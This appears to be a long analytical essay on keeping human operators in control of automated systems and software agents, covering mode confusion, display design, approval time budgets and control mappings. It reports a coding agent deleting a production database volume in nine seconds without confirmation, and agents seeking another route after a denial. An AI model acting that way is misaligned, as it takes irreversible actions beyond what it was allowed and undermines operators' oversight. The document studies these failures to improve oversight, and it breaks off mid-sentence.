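The agent and the operator's mental model of the agent each have two states, "ask" and "always allow", which makes four possible pairs. Both start in "ask", and pressing the button switches both to "always allow". When the task ends, the operator's model returns to "ask" but the agent doesn't, so the agent makes the next deletion without asking. Only changing the settings makes the two match again. No sequence of these events leads to the fourth pair, in which the agent asks when the operator expects it not to.

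Anyone could find this fault with pencil and paper, but real agents have many more states. An agent with three operating modes and ten permissions that can each be on or off has 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 states. If the operator's mental model has as many, there are about 9.4 million pairs of agent state and model state, though many may be impossible to reach. Rushby reports that model checkers, the programs that do this kind of search, routinely handle tens of millions of states.

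The result depends on which events the analyst has listed. Suppose the hospital's supplier changes the agent so that the permission ends when the agent reports the task as finished. If the analyst has listed only one event, "the task ends", the check now finds no difference. But the operator may think the task is over as soon as the patient-records system is running again, while the agent spends another ten minutes clearing up. If the analyst replaces the single event with "the records system restarts" and "the agent reports that it has finished", the check again finds a difference, which falls in the ten minutes when the operator is least likely to be watching.

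### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

Rushby demonstrated the method on an error involving the autopilot of the MD-88, a short-haul airliner. The error came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. MD-88 pilots choose how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. Separately, they arm a function called altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at the altitude they have set. When the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to a levelling mode and disarms altitude capture. If the pilot then selects a climbing mode, the autopilot leaves the levelling mode and will not stop the climb at the set altitude, because altitude capture is no longer armed.

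In the simulator, a captain cleared to climb to 5,000 feet set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture. At 4,000 feet he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered its levelling mode, and a tenth of a second after that he turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft flew through its assigned altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture had armed and then disarmed itself, and the only sign was a small window on the panel that had changed from "ALT" to blank.

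No display could have prevented the captain's error, because nobody can read and react in a tenth of a second. But the aircraft still had about 900 feet to climb before the error took effect, which takes about 14 seconds at 4,000 feet a minute. That might have been enough time to correct it if the display had made it obvious that nothing was set to end the climb.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: which of four modes it is in, and whether altitude capture is armed. A plausible pilot's model needs only one variable, the belief that the aircraft will level off at the set altitude. For the two to agree, that belief has to be true exactly when

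(capture is armed) or (the autopilot is in levelling mode).

A program called Murφ then tried the pilot's actions and the aircraft's approach to the altitude in every order, looking for a sequence that broke this rule. It took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time to find the captain's error: arm the capture, approach the altitude, then select vertical speed.

Leveson and Palmer had already found the same fault by manually examining a description of the autopilot. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made this change in his model, the program found a new surprise, in which a pilot who told the aircraft to hold its present altitude for a while would unknowingly disarm the capture. He corrected that, and another problem appeared. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling-off, to cancel it, would disarm the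 capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Once he made the model ignore the button at that point, the search found no errors.

The later faults show that a repair can create a new surprise, which is a reason to repeat the whole search after every change. They are not evidence about the MD-88, since Rushby writes that he has no idea whether his model represents the real autopilot accurately. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals of the design, but they did not report the problem with holding altitude that the program found immediately.

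Simulator tests with real pilots cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events, whereas a model checker covers all of them but uses a very simple model of the pilot. Rushby recommends the check as an addition to such tests because it leaves out most of what goes on in a pilot's head. It can't reveal that a pilot was too busy to look, or knew the right rule but failed to recall it. Analysts also can't observe anyone's mental model directly, so they have to build one from training material or from what operators say they expect, and a clean result means only that the machine agrees with that model.

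An analyst can also use the method to check an instruction manual, by writing it out as states and transitions and comparing it with the machine. Rushby also suggests comparing the mental model that pilots acquire on one aircraft with how another type behaves, to find out what their conversion training should stress. After a software update, the hospital could likewise compare what its operators learned about the old version of the agent with how the new one behaves.

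### Displays that look the same in two states

If two states look identical on the screen but respond differently to the same event, an operator who relies on the screen cannot predict the response. The hospital's agent might show the same screen between requests in both "ask" and "always allow" modes, and an operator who had just come on shift could not tell which mode it was in. Rushby cites an analysis by Degani and Heymann of an autopilot then in use that left its pilots unable to predict the results of certain actions.

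Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, searched the specification of a system for drivers for faults that could confuse them about its mode. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for showing the driver the system's internal state. In 23 transitions, the specification allowed more than one outcome, so two manufacturers could follow it and build cars that behave differently. These counts don't show how many of the faults would confuse a driver on the road.

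The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had the same defect. It showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, so it looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open. The operators had to rely on other readings. According to Cummings and colleagues, they thought the reactor had enough coolant because of the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. They concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that didn't fit.

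A sensor on the valve itself would have distinguished the two states, and a gauge for the coolant in the core would have shown the effect that mattered. Similarly, a display for a software agent can show the command ("delete command sent"), what happened to the volume ("volume deleted"), or the effect the hospital cares about ("the pharmacy can still open tonight's orders"). To check that effect, whoever builds the display must first know that the pharmacy uses the volume.

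Rushby also tested whether a display could help a forgetful pilot. When he added an event in which the pilot misremembers whether the aircraft will level off, the check failed in many places. He then added a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot would look at it before every action. He also relaxed the rule so that the pilot's belief had to be correct only after the pilot had acted. With these changes, the program found no errors.

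That relaxed rule would not protect the hospital. Its operator believes that the agent will ask, does nothing, and loses the volume. The relaxed check applies only when the operator acts, so it would miss this mistake. If an agent can act while its operator is idle, the operator's belief must also be correct before each of the agent's actions. An indicator that people look at only before they press something can't ensure that.

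### Mode displays, cues and predicted paths

A permanent mode display helps only people who look at it. Woods and Sarter describe the mode labels on airliners' main flight displays as crude and doubt that minor adjustments would help much. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". Telling pilots to look more closely or call out each change generally doesn't work either. When 12 qualified pilots and eight aerospace engineers tried a redesigned mode display in a flight simulator, their eyes rested on it for shorter periods and they reported less workload. This suggests the new display was easier to read, but not that people would notice a change while looking at something else.

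The wording also matters, because an operator who reads "outage mode" still has to remember what the agent does in that mode. "Deletes after 30 seconds unless you refuse" takes up more room, but the operator can read what the agent will do instead of having to remember it.

A sound or a vibration against the skin can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. It could have marked the moment when the MD-88's autopilot disarmed the capture. But a cue that signals only mode changes would not have helped the hospital operator, who believed the agent's mode had changed when the task ended, although it had not. The Interflug captain was in the same position when he pushed the column and the autopilot stayed on. Operators in these cases need to learn that the mode has *not* changed, at the moment when they are likely to think it has. The hospital's agent could show "Still deleting without asking" whenever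 a task ends.

Too many cues can be as unhelpful as too few. Woods and Sarter suggest that a sound for every automatic trim adjustment would probably play too often, and that alarms with a fixed threshold often come too early or too late. They prefer signals that build gradually as the automation approaches the limit of what it can handle, and a warning when pilot and automation are competing for the same control surface. That warning would have described the Interflug captain's situation exactly, although his crew missed the alerts they did get. The formal check can help limit the number of cues because it identifies the events after which the operator's prediction is wrong.

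Predictive displays show what the automation is about to do. Woods and Sarter cite the moving map, which lets pilots see the horizontal route ahead and spot trouble at a glance. A similar display for altitude would have shown the MD-88's path crossing 5,000 feet without levelling off. In Johnson and Pritchett's simulator, it would have shown that the descent was too steep. The pilot could have recognised either problem without knowing which mode had caused it, a large advantage over a mode label. Woods and Sarter caution that such a display is much harder to design for altitude than for the horizontal route. They base their case for it on what crews missed with existing displays, not on a trial of the new one.

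A predictive display can also be convincing but wrong. At Three Mile Island, a display that based the relief valve's position on the signal to close it would have shown a steady coolant level while the reactor was losing water. The prediction has to start from measurements of what the equipment is doing.

### Showing the agent's reasoning

Designers can also show an agent's goal, its reasons for choosing an action and the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this agent transparency. It is meant to help the operator judge a proposed action before the agent takes it, unlike a record of steps already taken.

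*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of which were wrong. The researchers compared three levels of access to the agent's reasoning and measured complacency by how many wrong suggestions participants accepted.

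In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency rose, performance fell and participants' trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the route RoboLeader proposed. Access to its reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and individual differences seemed to matter more. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about the task may offset some of the harm caused by reasoning that suits the task poorly.

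If this holds for software agents, the hospital should make sure the operator can see what is on the volume and which systems use it before it worries about showing the agent's reasons for wanting to delete it. Those reasons may help an operator who has no other information, but one who can see last night's medication orders on the volume hardly needs them. A detail the operator can't interpret, such as an unexplained confidence score, could make matters worse. Like an operator judging an approval request, a person choosing a convoy route accepts or rejects a machine's proposal, so that task is a closer match than flying an aircraft. But the experiments did not involve a language model, whose account of its own reasons may be fluent and wrong.

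Time also limits how much reasoning an operator can use. Scali and Macredie argue in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* that as time gets shorter, an agent can only compress what it communicates or leave some of it out. They propose that it switch to a more abstract description when the situation becomes too complex. In their example, an agent guides a driver to a series of places. When there are few, it gives the exact position of each and the planned order of visits. When there are many, it shows only the next one and a map of where the others are most concentrated. Scali and Macredie had not yet tested this proposal.

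Scali and Macredie's proposal gives the agent another mode, because the same screen would then mean different things at different times. A driver who missed the switch between descriptions might think the one place shown was the only one left to visit. Scali and Macredie recognise this risk and suggest that the agent should announce the switch, that the two descriptions should look clearly different, and that people should practise with both beforehand. An analyst who checks such an agent should include the change of description among its states.

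## Work out how much time the operator has, and what a shortage does

A display that shows exactly what an agent is about to do can still appear too late to be useful. Whoever sets up the supervision has to compare the time available with the time an operator needs to notice an action, read about it, decide and respond. An operator who needs more time than is available either misses the deadline or decides on less evidence.

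Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators and from laboratory tasks in which a computer gives advice. The rest comes from two air accidents and a deletion by a coding agent. None of the experiments put a countdown on a software agent's approval request, so their figures in seconds don't apply to such requests, but the method of adding up the time each step takes still does.

### Adding up the seconds

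In the invented hospital, the operator has 30 seconds to answer the agent's request to delete a volume. An assessor who timed operators in a simulation might get figures like these:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the request while working in another window | 8 |
| Read it | 12 |
| Find out which systems use the volume | 45 |
| Decide | 5 |
| Find and press "refuse" | 2 |
| The agent receives the refusal and cancels the deletion | 1 |
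| **Total** | **73** |

The operator needs 73 seconds and has 30. Reading faster isn't enough, since someone who read the request instantly would still need 61. If the request listed the systems that use the volume, and checking them took 5 seconds instead of 45, the total would fall to 33. Adding a sound that also cut the time to notice from 8 seconds to 3 would reduce it to 28. The operator would then have two seconds to spare, too few to correct a mistaken press if a button does the opposite of what they expect.

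The operator's time runs out when the effect becomes irreversible, which isn't always when the countdown ends. If the storage system keeps deleted volumes for a day, the operator has a day to recover the medication orders. But the nurses who need the orders tonight have to manage without them until someone restores the volume.

### How long drivers take to respond

Drivers go through similar steps when an automated car asks them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists the steps as perceiving the signal, processing it, choosing a response, moving hands and feet to the controls, and steering or braking. It also compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them done in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that these averages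 ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Part of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. The longest average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, while drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7.

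An observed response time is therefore a poor measure of the time people need. If hospital operators answer within 20 seconds under a 30-second countdown, they may just have adapted to it. The assessor should also time them without a deadline and compare how often they are right in each condition.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. They responded faster when the request to take over came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, so averages from repeated trials may understate how long a driver takes to respond the first time. Age had no consistent effect.

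An average also doesn't show how long the slowest people take. In one condition that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these drivers' times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10.3. A time budget equal to the average would leave far too many of them without enough time. Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the meta-analysis measured how fast drivers took over but not how well.

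Liang and colleagues propose setting each budget as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They argue that outcomes improve as the buffer grows but get worse if it is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They describe this relationship only qualitatively, so it can't be used to set the buffer's length. Takeover times on real roads may also differ from those in simulators. From 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, they calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

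### How many requests one person can review

An operator may have enough time to review one request but not all the requests that arrive in an hour. If each review takes *t* seconds, an operator can complete at most 3,600/*t* in an hour. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues spent a median of 33.2 seconds on a request that spelled out the action's consequence and 16.3 seconds on a short conventional one. At those speeds, an operator could handle at most about 108 of the first kind or 221 of the second in an hour.

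Nobody would reach these figures in practice, because that would require taking no breaks, doing nothing else and always having the next request waiting. The calculation also uses the median review time as the average, although a few very long reviews can pull the average well above it. Zhang and colleagues found that average takeover times were about 12% longer than the medians. If the same were true of reviews, the limit of 108 would fall to about 97.

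Requests also arrive unevenly, so they queue. If they come at random moments and the length of reviews varies randomly too (an exponential distribution), a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

wait = *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the operator's time spent on reviews. If reviews average 33.2 seconds and 54 requests arrive an hour, half the maximum, the average wait is 33 seconds, which is already longer than the hospital's whole countdown. At 80 requests an hour, the average wait is 93 seconds, so an operator can be idle for a quarter of the shift and still get to most requests too late.

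Suppose the hospital runs five agents, each of which sends 30 requests an hour. At 33.2 seconds a review, the operator falls behind by about 42 requests every hour. To keep up, they would have to spend no more than 24 seconds on each. They could review the short conventional request in that time, but volunteers who saw it allowed more than half of the harmful actions. Using it to clear the queue would only hide the shortage of time.

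Software agents often set no deadline for approvals. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that connect a language model to tools and pass on its commands, and found that four let an approval request wait indefinitely. The pressure then comes from the queue and from the operator's other work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, gradually becoming less careful, and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. These are self-reports, so they show that this happens but not how often.

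### Deciding on less evidence

The diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe fast choices between two answers, shows why hurrying can lead to more mistakes. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches one of two bounds. If the evidence reaches +*a*, they approve the request, and if it reaches −*a*, they refuse it. The evidence drifts towards the right answer at an average speed *v*, but random noise can carry it to the wrong bound. Someone in a hurry sets the bounds closer together, so they decide sooner, but noise is more likely to carry the evidence to the wrong one.

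If the evidence starts halfway between the bounds and the noise has a strength of 1, the probability of a wrong answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*))

where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. With *v* = 1, lowering *a* from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. The average time to reach a bound is *a* tanh(*av*)/*v*, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. It falls from 1.36 to 0.48 units, so the operator saves about two-thirds of the time and makes almost four times as many errors.

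An operator who has just approved 40 harmless requests may start out leaning towards "approve". If the evidence starts a distance *b* towards that bound, the probability of approving a harmful request is

*P* = (exp(2*bv*) − exp(−2*av*)) / (exp(2*av*) − exp(−2*av*))

Replacing *b* with −*b* in the same formula gives the probability of refusing a harmless action. The table compares a careful operator with a hurried one, again with *v* = 1.

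| | Careful (*a* = 1.5) | Hurried (*a* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a harmful request, no leaning | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Approves a harmful request, *b* = 0.375 | 10.3% | 44.5% |
| Refuses a harmless request, *b* = 0.375 | 2.1% | 5.9% |

The leaning is the same size in both columns, but it covers a quarter of the distance to the careful operator's bound and half the distance to the hurried operator's. A hurried operator therefore gives more weight to what they expected before reading the request.

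If one request in 20 is harmful, leaning towards "approve" lowers the hurried operator's overall error rate from 18.2% to 7.8%, because the operator avoids many mistaken refusals. But the operator then approves almost half of the harmful requests, which could be hard to see in their record.

These illustrative numbers don't come from any real operator. Researchers built the model for fast, simple choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Reading a request is different because an operator might learn almost nothing from the first three lines and everything they need from the fourth, which names the pharmacy. If the request never mentions the pharmacy, the evidence may not favor either choice. With *v* = 0 and no leaning, the model gives an error rate of 50% however far apart the bounds are, so extra time doesn't help.

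### Advice under a deadline

Experiments on computer advice partly support this. In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, whose task was the closest to an approval request, participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a computer's suggestions. They noticed fewer of the computer's errors with 12 seconds than with 25, according to the summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

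Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey, in which people searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter time hurt their performance whether or not a computer advised them. Those with advice agreed with many of the computer's incorrect recommendations, but removing the advice would not have given them more time to look.

People may also turn to automation more often under pressure without doing worse. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues) analysed results from 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who assigned missiles to missions. They could plan by hand or ask the computer for a plan that met all the fixed requirements but usually wasn't the best available. They had five minutes in the low-pressure version. In the high-pressure version,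 new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

The odds of using the automation more were twice as high in the high-pressure version (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Part of this increase may be due to the new orders, which gave participants a second plan to make and so another occasion to use the automation. Neither overall performance nor the sequences of actions participants used to solve the problem differed significantly, but with only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either.

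Relying on the automation often made sense in this task. The best performer under high pressure trusted the computer's plan, asked for it after the new orders arrived and then improved one pair of assignments. Several others said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it. So pressure can also stop people from using help that would have saved them time. Because the computer's plans never broke a fixed requirement, the experiment can't show whether participants would have caught a harmful one.

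Salatino and colleagues' own experiment found no clear increase in reliance. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision, with or without a recommendation from an AI system. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't and 60% of those that posed a moral dilemma. The only significant influence the researchers reported on the share of attacks was the type of scenario.

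That isn't evidence that the cadets resisted the advice, because Salatino and colleagues don't report how often they followed it, and people can follow advice more often without attacking more often if some of it is to hold fire. The cadets did feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds, and from 75.2 without the AI system to 69.1 with it. Both drops are small, and neither shows that decisions got worse.

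Pressure may also narrow what people consider. Singh and Ramchurn (2023), in *The effect of automated agents on individual performance under induced stress*, report that people who worked alongside automated agents under time pressure and distracting noise concentrated on immediate concerns and found it harder to weigh several options. The noise means the result can't be attributed to time pressure alone. An operator focused this narrowly might check that a volume is large enough to solve the space problem without checking what else is on it.

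Together, these experiments give good reason to expect that a short deadline will make operators worse at catching an agent's errors. There is less reason to assume that operators will agree with the agent more often, because some will refuse to use it and others will run out of time.

### The response that Boeing assumed on the 737 MAX

A manufacturer can also get the time wrong by assuming how quickly people will understand a failure. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

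*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares Boeing's assumptions with what three crews did. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches. US certification guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to classify the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

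Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated a faulty sensor. On the real flights, a faulty reading set off several warnings at once. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. MCAS began to push the nose down only after the crew retracted the flaps, when they were already dealing with the other warnings.

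| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches. Switched the motor back on, saw the problem return and cut it out again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered two movements, then apparently used the cutout switches. The nose remained heavy, and the motor was apparently on again shortly before the crash | All 157 people on board died |

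The Lion Air accident crew repeatedly countered the individual movements, and did so quickly enough, but they did not identify the source of the movements and disconnect it. A test that timed only their first correction could have counted them as successful. Takeover studies that stop timing at a driver's first steering or braking input have the same weakness.

The case also shows that a crew can have minutes and still be short of time. After each correction, the pilots had five seconds before the next movement, and in that time they had to fly the aircraft and look for the cause. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple warnings affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider every warning that could accompany a failure. The NTSB relied on preliminary reports from foreign investigations that were still under way, so its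 account of the crews' actions does not fully explain the accidents.

At the hospital, the assessor should therefore time operators during a realistic outage, with phones ringing and other alarms on the screen. A test in a quiet room with a single request would repeat Boeing's mistake. The assessor should also measure how long operators take to stop the cause of a problem, since refusing one deletion achieves little if the agent sends another request a few seconds later.

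### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left the operator no time to intervene. According to the founder's account in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent got no confirmation prompt and no warning about production data. Techzine reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credentials problem, and that a single command was enough to delete the storage volume.

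Nine seconds is much less than the 16.3 seconds volunteers typically took to answer even a short approval request. The operator had even less time than that to act, because there was no request or warning, and the first sign anyone could have acted on may have been the missing data.

Whether the customer could undo the deletion depended on how the command reached Railway, the company that hosted the database. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's API, an interface through which programs send commands, where the same deletion took effect immediately and the customer could not undo it. An operator who knew only the website would have had good reason to expect the 48 hours.

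Railway later restored the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports, so Techzine's statement that some of it was beyond recovery was wrong. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the website, so the founder had reason to believe the data was gone for good. Restoring the data did not undo the outage or give rental firms back the hours they had spent reconstructing bookings.

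Railway (2026) announced in May that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours. This gives the operator two days to act instead of seconds, but only if they notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a little-used volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody looks until Monday morning, the two days have passed.

### What to change when the time is too short

When an operator needs more time than they have, the designer can slow the agent, delay the action's effect, make the effect reversible, refuse the action by default, or take the decision away from the operator. The best choice depends on the situation, and some of these can be combined.

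**Slowing the agent** reduces the number of requests and gives the operator a chance to stay involved. In *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, Goodman, Miller and colleagues studied 36 people playing a game in which they drew routes for spaceships. A new ship appeared every 2 seconds, but a person needed 2.6 seconds on average to deal with one. An agent drew a straight route for any ship that the player left alone for 2 seconds. With its help, players scored 39% more points and became supervisors who corrected the agent's work. They drew only 23 routes per game instead of 126 and redrew twice as many existing ones.

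Goodman and colleagues then simulated slower agents. As the agent's delay rose from 0.1 to 11.6 seconds, the simulated players drew more of the routes themselves, their workload rose and the score fell. The researchers had no data on whether people step in more often when the agent is slow, so they assumed it, and the simulation is not evidence for it. The simulation does show the harm in slowing an agent that people use for its speed. In the hospital, limiting how many deletions the agent may request per hour would shrink the queue, but it would not help with a single deletion that takes effect in seconds.

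**Delaying the effect** lets the agent do everything else at full speed. Abdelwahab describes a feature that collects changes so that the user can review them together before any take effect. The hospital could let its agent search and prepare deletions immediately but hold the deletions until someone has checked them. A delay works best when waiting does little harm. Waiting does more harm during an outage, so the hospital may have to accept a shorter delay or put a second person on the reviews. A car can delay reaching an obstacle by braking while it asks the driver to take over, one of the fallback actions that Liang and colleagues describe. At 50 kilometres an hour, it takes twice as long to reach the obstacle as it would at 100.

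**Making the effect reversible** is usually better than lengthening a countdown, because the operator can judge the result instead of predicting it. But it can defeat the action's purpose. If the storage system keeps a deleted volume on the same disks for 48 hours, the deletion frees no space and the hospital's records system still can't restart. The agent would have to move the volume elsewhere. Some effects can't be undone, such as those of an email the recipient has already read. Undoing others repairs only part of the damage, as PocketOS's customers found during the outage.

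**Refusing by default** means that an action doesn't go ahead if nobody answers in time. It suits the hospital's deletion if a longer outage would do less harm than losing medication orders, and the hospital should work out which is worse before it sets the countdown. Refusing is the wrong default for a car heading for an obstacle, because doing nothing is dangerous.

The agent also needs to know why it didn't get permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a program that, when it shut down to restart, answered open requests with "cancel", which the agent took for a refusal by the user. An agent that instead mistook a real refusal for a missing answer could ask again and again. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a denial, so an operator who runs out of time on one request could then face a second one that would have the same effect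 in a different way.

**Removing the human decision** makes sense when even a fast and attentive operator couldn't respond in time. Rules set in advance can still limit what the agent does. The hospital could decide, before any outage, that the agent may delete temporary files during one but never a volume that another system has written to in the past month. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* likewise includes prepared routines among its six guidelines for planning under pressure, which are based on the literature and workshops with experts rather than a trial.

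People still make the judgement in that case, but earlier and with more time. They may also get it wrong, because they have to foresee situations that an operator on the night could see. For example, a volume that the pharmacy writes to only once a quarter would pass the one-month test. The storage system should enforce such a rule, since the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The founder of PocketOS called his agent's written safety rules "advisory, not enforcing".

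Keeping an approval button that nobody has time to use is worse than any of these choices. The operator can't prevent the harm, but the log will show that a person was in charge. If the hospital can't extend the half-minute or reduce the work the operator must do in it, it should remove the button and decide in advance what the agent may do.

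## Make the controls do what people expect

An operator at the hospital who decides to refuse a deletion with two seconds left has time for one press. If the button does something other than refuse the deletion, the hospital loses the volume even though the operator understood the request.

Psychologists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1950s. They found that people respond faster and make fewer errors when a response matches the signal that prompts it, and they call this match stimulus–response compatibility. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments with lights, keys and joysticks and from a mock-up of a mining machine. The evidence on software agents is limited to one well-documented incident, the makers' own documentation and an experiment with standing permissions, so applying the older results to agents is largely an analogy.

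### Lights and movements

In 1953, Fitts and Seeger had people respond to eight lights arranged in a circle by moving a stylus along one of eight paths. They were faster and more accurate when the paths also formed a circle than when the paths formed a square or two separate lines (described in Vu, Rabas and Roberson, 2009, *The Effects of Practice and Speed Stress with Different Stimulus-Response Mappings*).

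A year later, Fitts and Deininger used a circle for both and changed which movement belonged to which light. In the matching version, people moved the stylus to the top when the top light came on. In the mirrored version, they moved it to the left when a light on the right came on. In the random version, no rule connected the two, so people had to memorise every pair. They were fastest with the matching version, slower with the mirrored one and slowest with the random one, so a mapping that goes against people's habits is still easier to use if it follows a rule.

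A control panel can have the right layout but still pair its buttons with the wrong screens. For example, if four buttons sit in a row under four screens and the leftmost button works the rightmost screen, the operator is using Fitts and Deininger's mirrored pairing.

### When left depends on where the operator is looking

A compatible crane control or joystick moves in the same direction as the machine. This is simple while the operator faces the machine, but "the same direction" can mean several things once they turn away. In *Directional stimulus-response compatibility*, Worringham and Beringer (1998) compared three possible rules: the hand moves in the same direction as the object in the room, the hand moves in the direction that would look the same if the operator were watching the hand, or the operator uses the muscles that normally produce a movement in that direction.

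Suppose an operator sits facing north, looks left at a screen in the west and holds a joystick out to the right, in the east. North is on the operator's right when looking west, so a cursor that moves right on the screen is moving north. The hand should also move north under the room rule. But if the operator turned to look at the hand, a movement north would appear to go left, so the hand should move south under the visual-field rule.

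Worringham and Beringer tested 128 right-handed young adults, half in Michigan and half in New Mexico. Each used a joystick to move a cursor onto a target as fast as possible and keep it there for 0.3 seconds. Nobody told them which way the joystick worked. Some faced the screen, and others sat sideways with the arm holding the joystick pointing away from the screen. Some held the joystick thumb up and others thumb down, which reversed the muscles they needed. The eight groups covered every combination of the three rules.

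Only the visual-field rule made a significant difference:

| | Joystick followed the visual-field rule | Joystick broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the joystick moved | 531 ms | 627 ms |
| Time to reach the target | 692 ms | 766 ms |
| Time to settle on the target | 338 ms | 445 ms |
| Trials that began in the wrong direction | Just over 1% | Nearly 20% |

The three delays add up to about a quarter of a second, which matters little to someone reading an approval request. The wrong starts matter more, because a crane that swings a load the wrong way can hit someone before the operator corrects it. When the joystick broke the rule, the cursor also went about 44% further in the wrong direction before people reversed it, though the other groups made too few errors to test that difference statistically. Worringham and Beringer suggest that someone who makes the "natural" movement has done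 what they planned, so they notice the error only when they see the result.

Wrong starts became rarer with practice. In the last of seven blocks, the groups whose joystick followed the rule made no wrong starts in 512 trials, while the others still made 60. Each person had only 56 trials, far less practice than a crane driver gets in a day, so the experiment can't show how small the gap would become with more practice.

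In a cab that turns with the boom, the room rule and the visual-field rule always match. They can differ for truck-mounted cranes and overhead hoists, because the operator may face or look in different directions. Labelling a lever "left" can't solve this, since the operator's left changes when they walk round the machine.

### Seeing the machine through a camera

A remote operator has the same problem when the camera doesn't point in the direction they would naturally assume. Worringham and Beringer's sideways participants were in a similar position, watching a movement in one direction while their hand was in another. But the experiment didn't use a rotated or delayed picture, so what follows is based on geometry and inference.

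Imagine a camera looking straight down on a small vehicle. If someone has mounted the camera with a twist of angle θ, a forward push on the joystick moves the vehicle at angle θ to the upward direction on the screen. For each metre the vehicle travels, it moves

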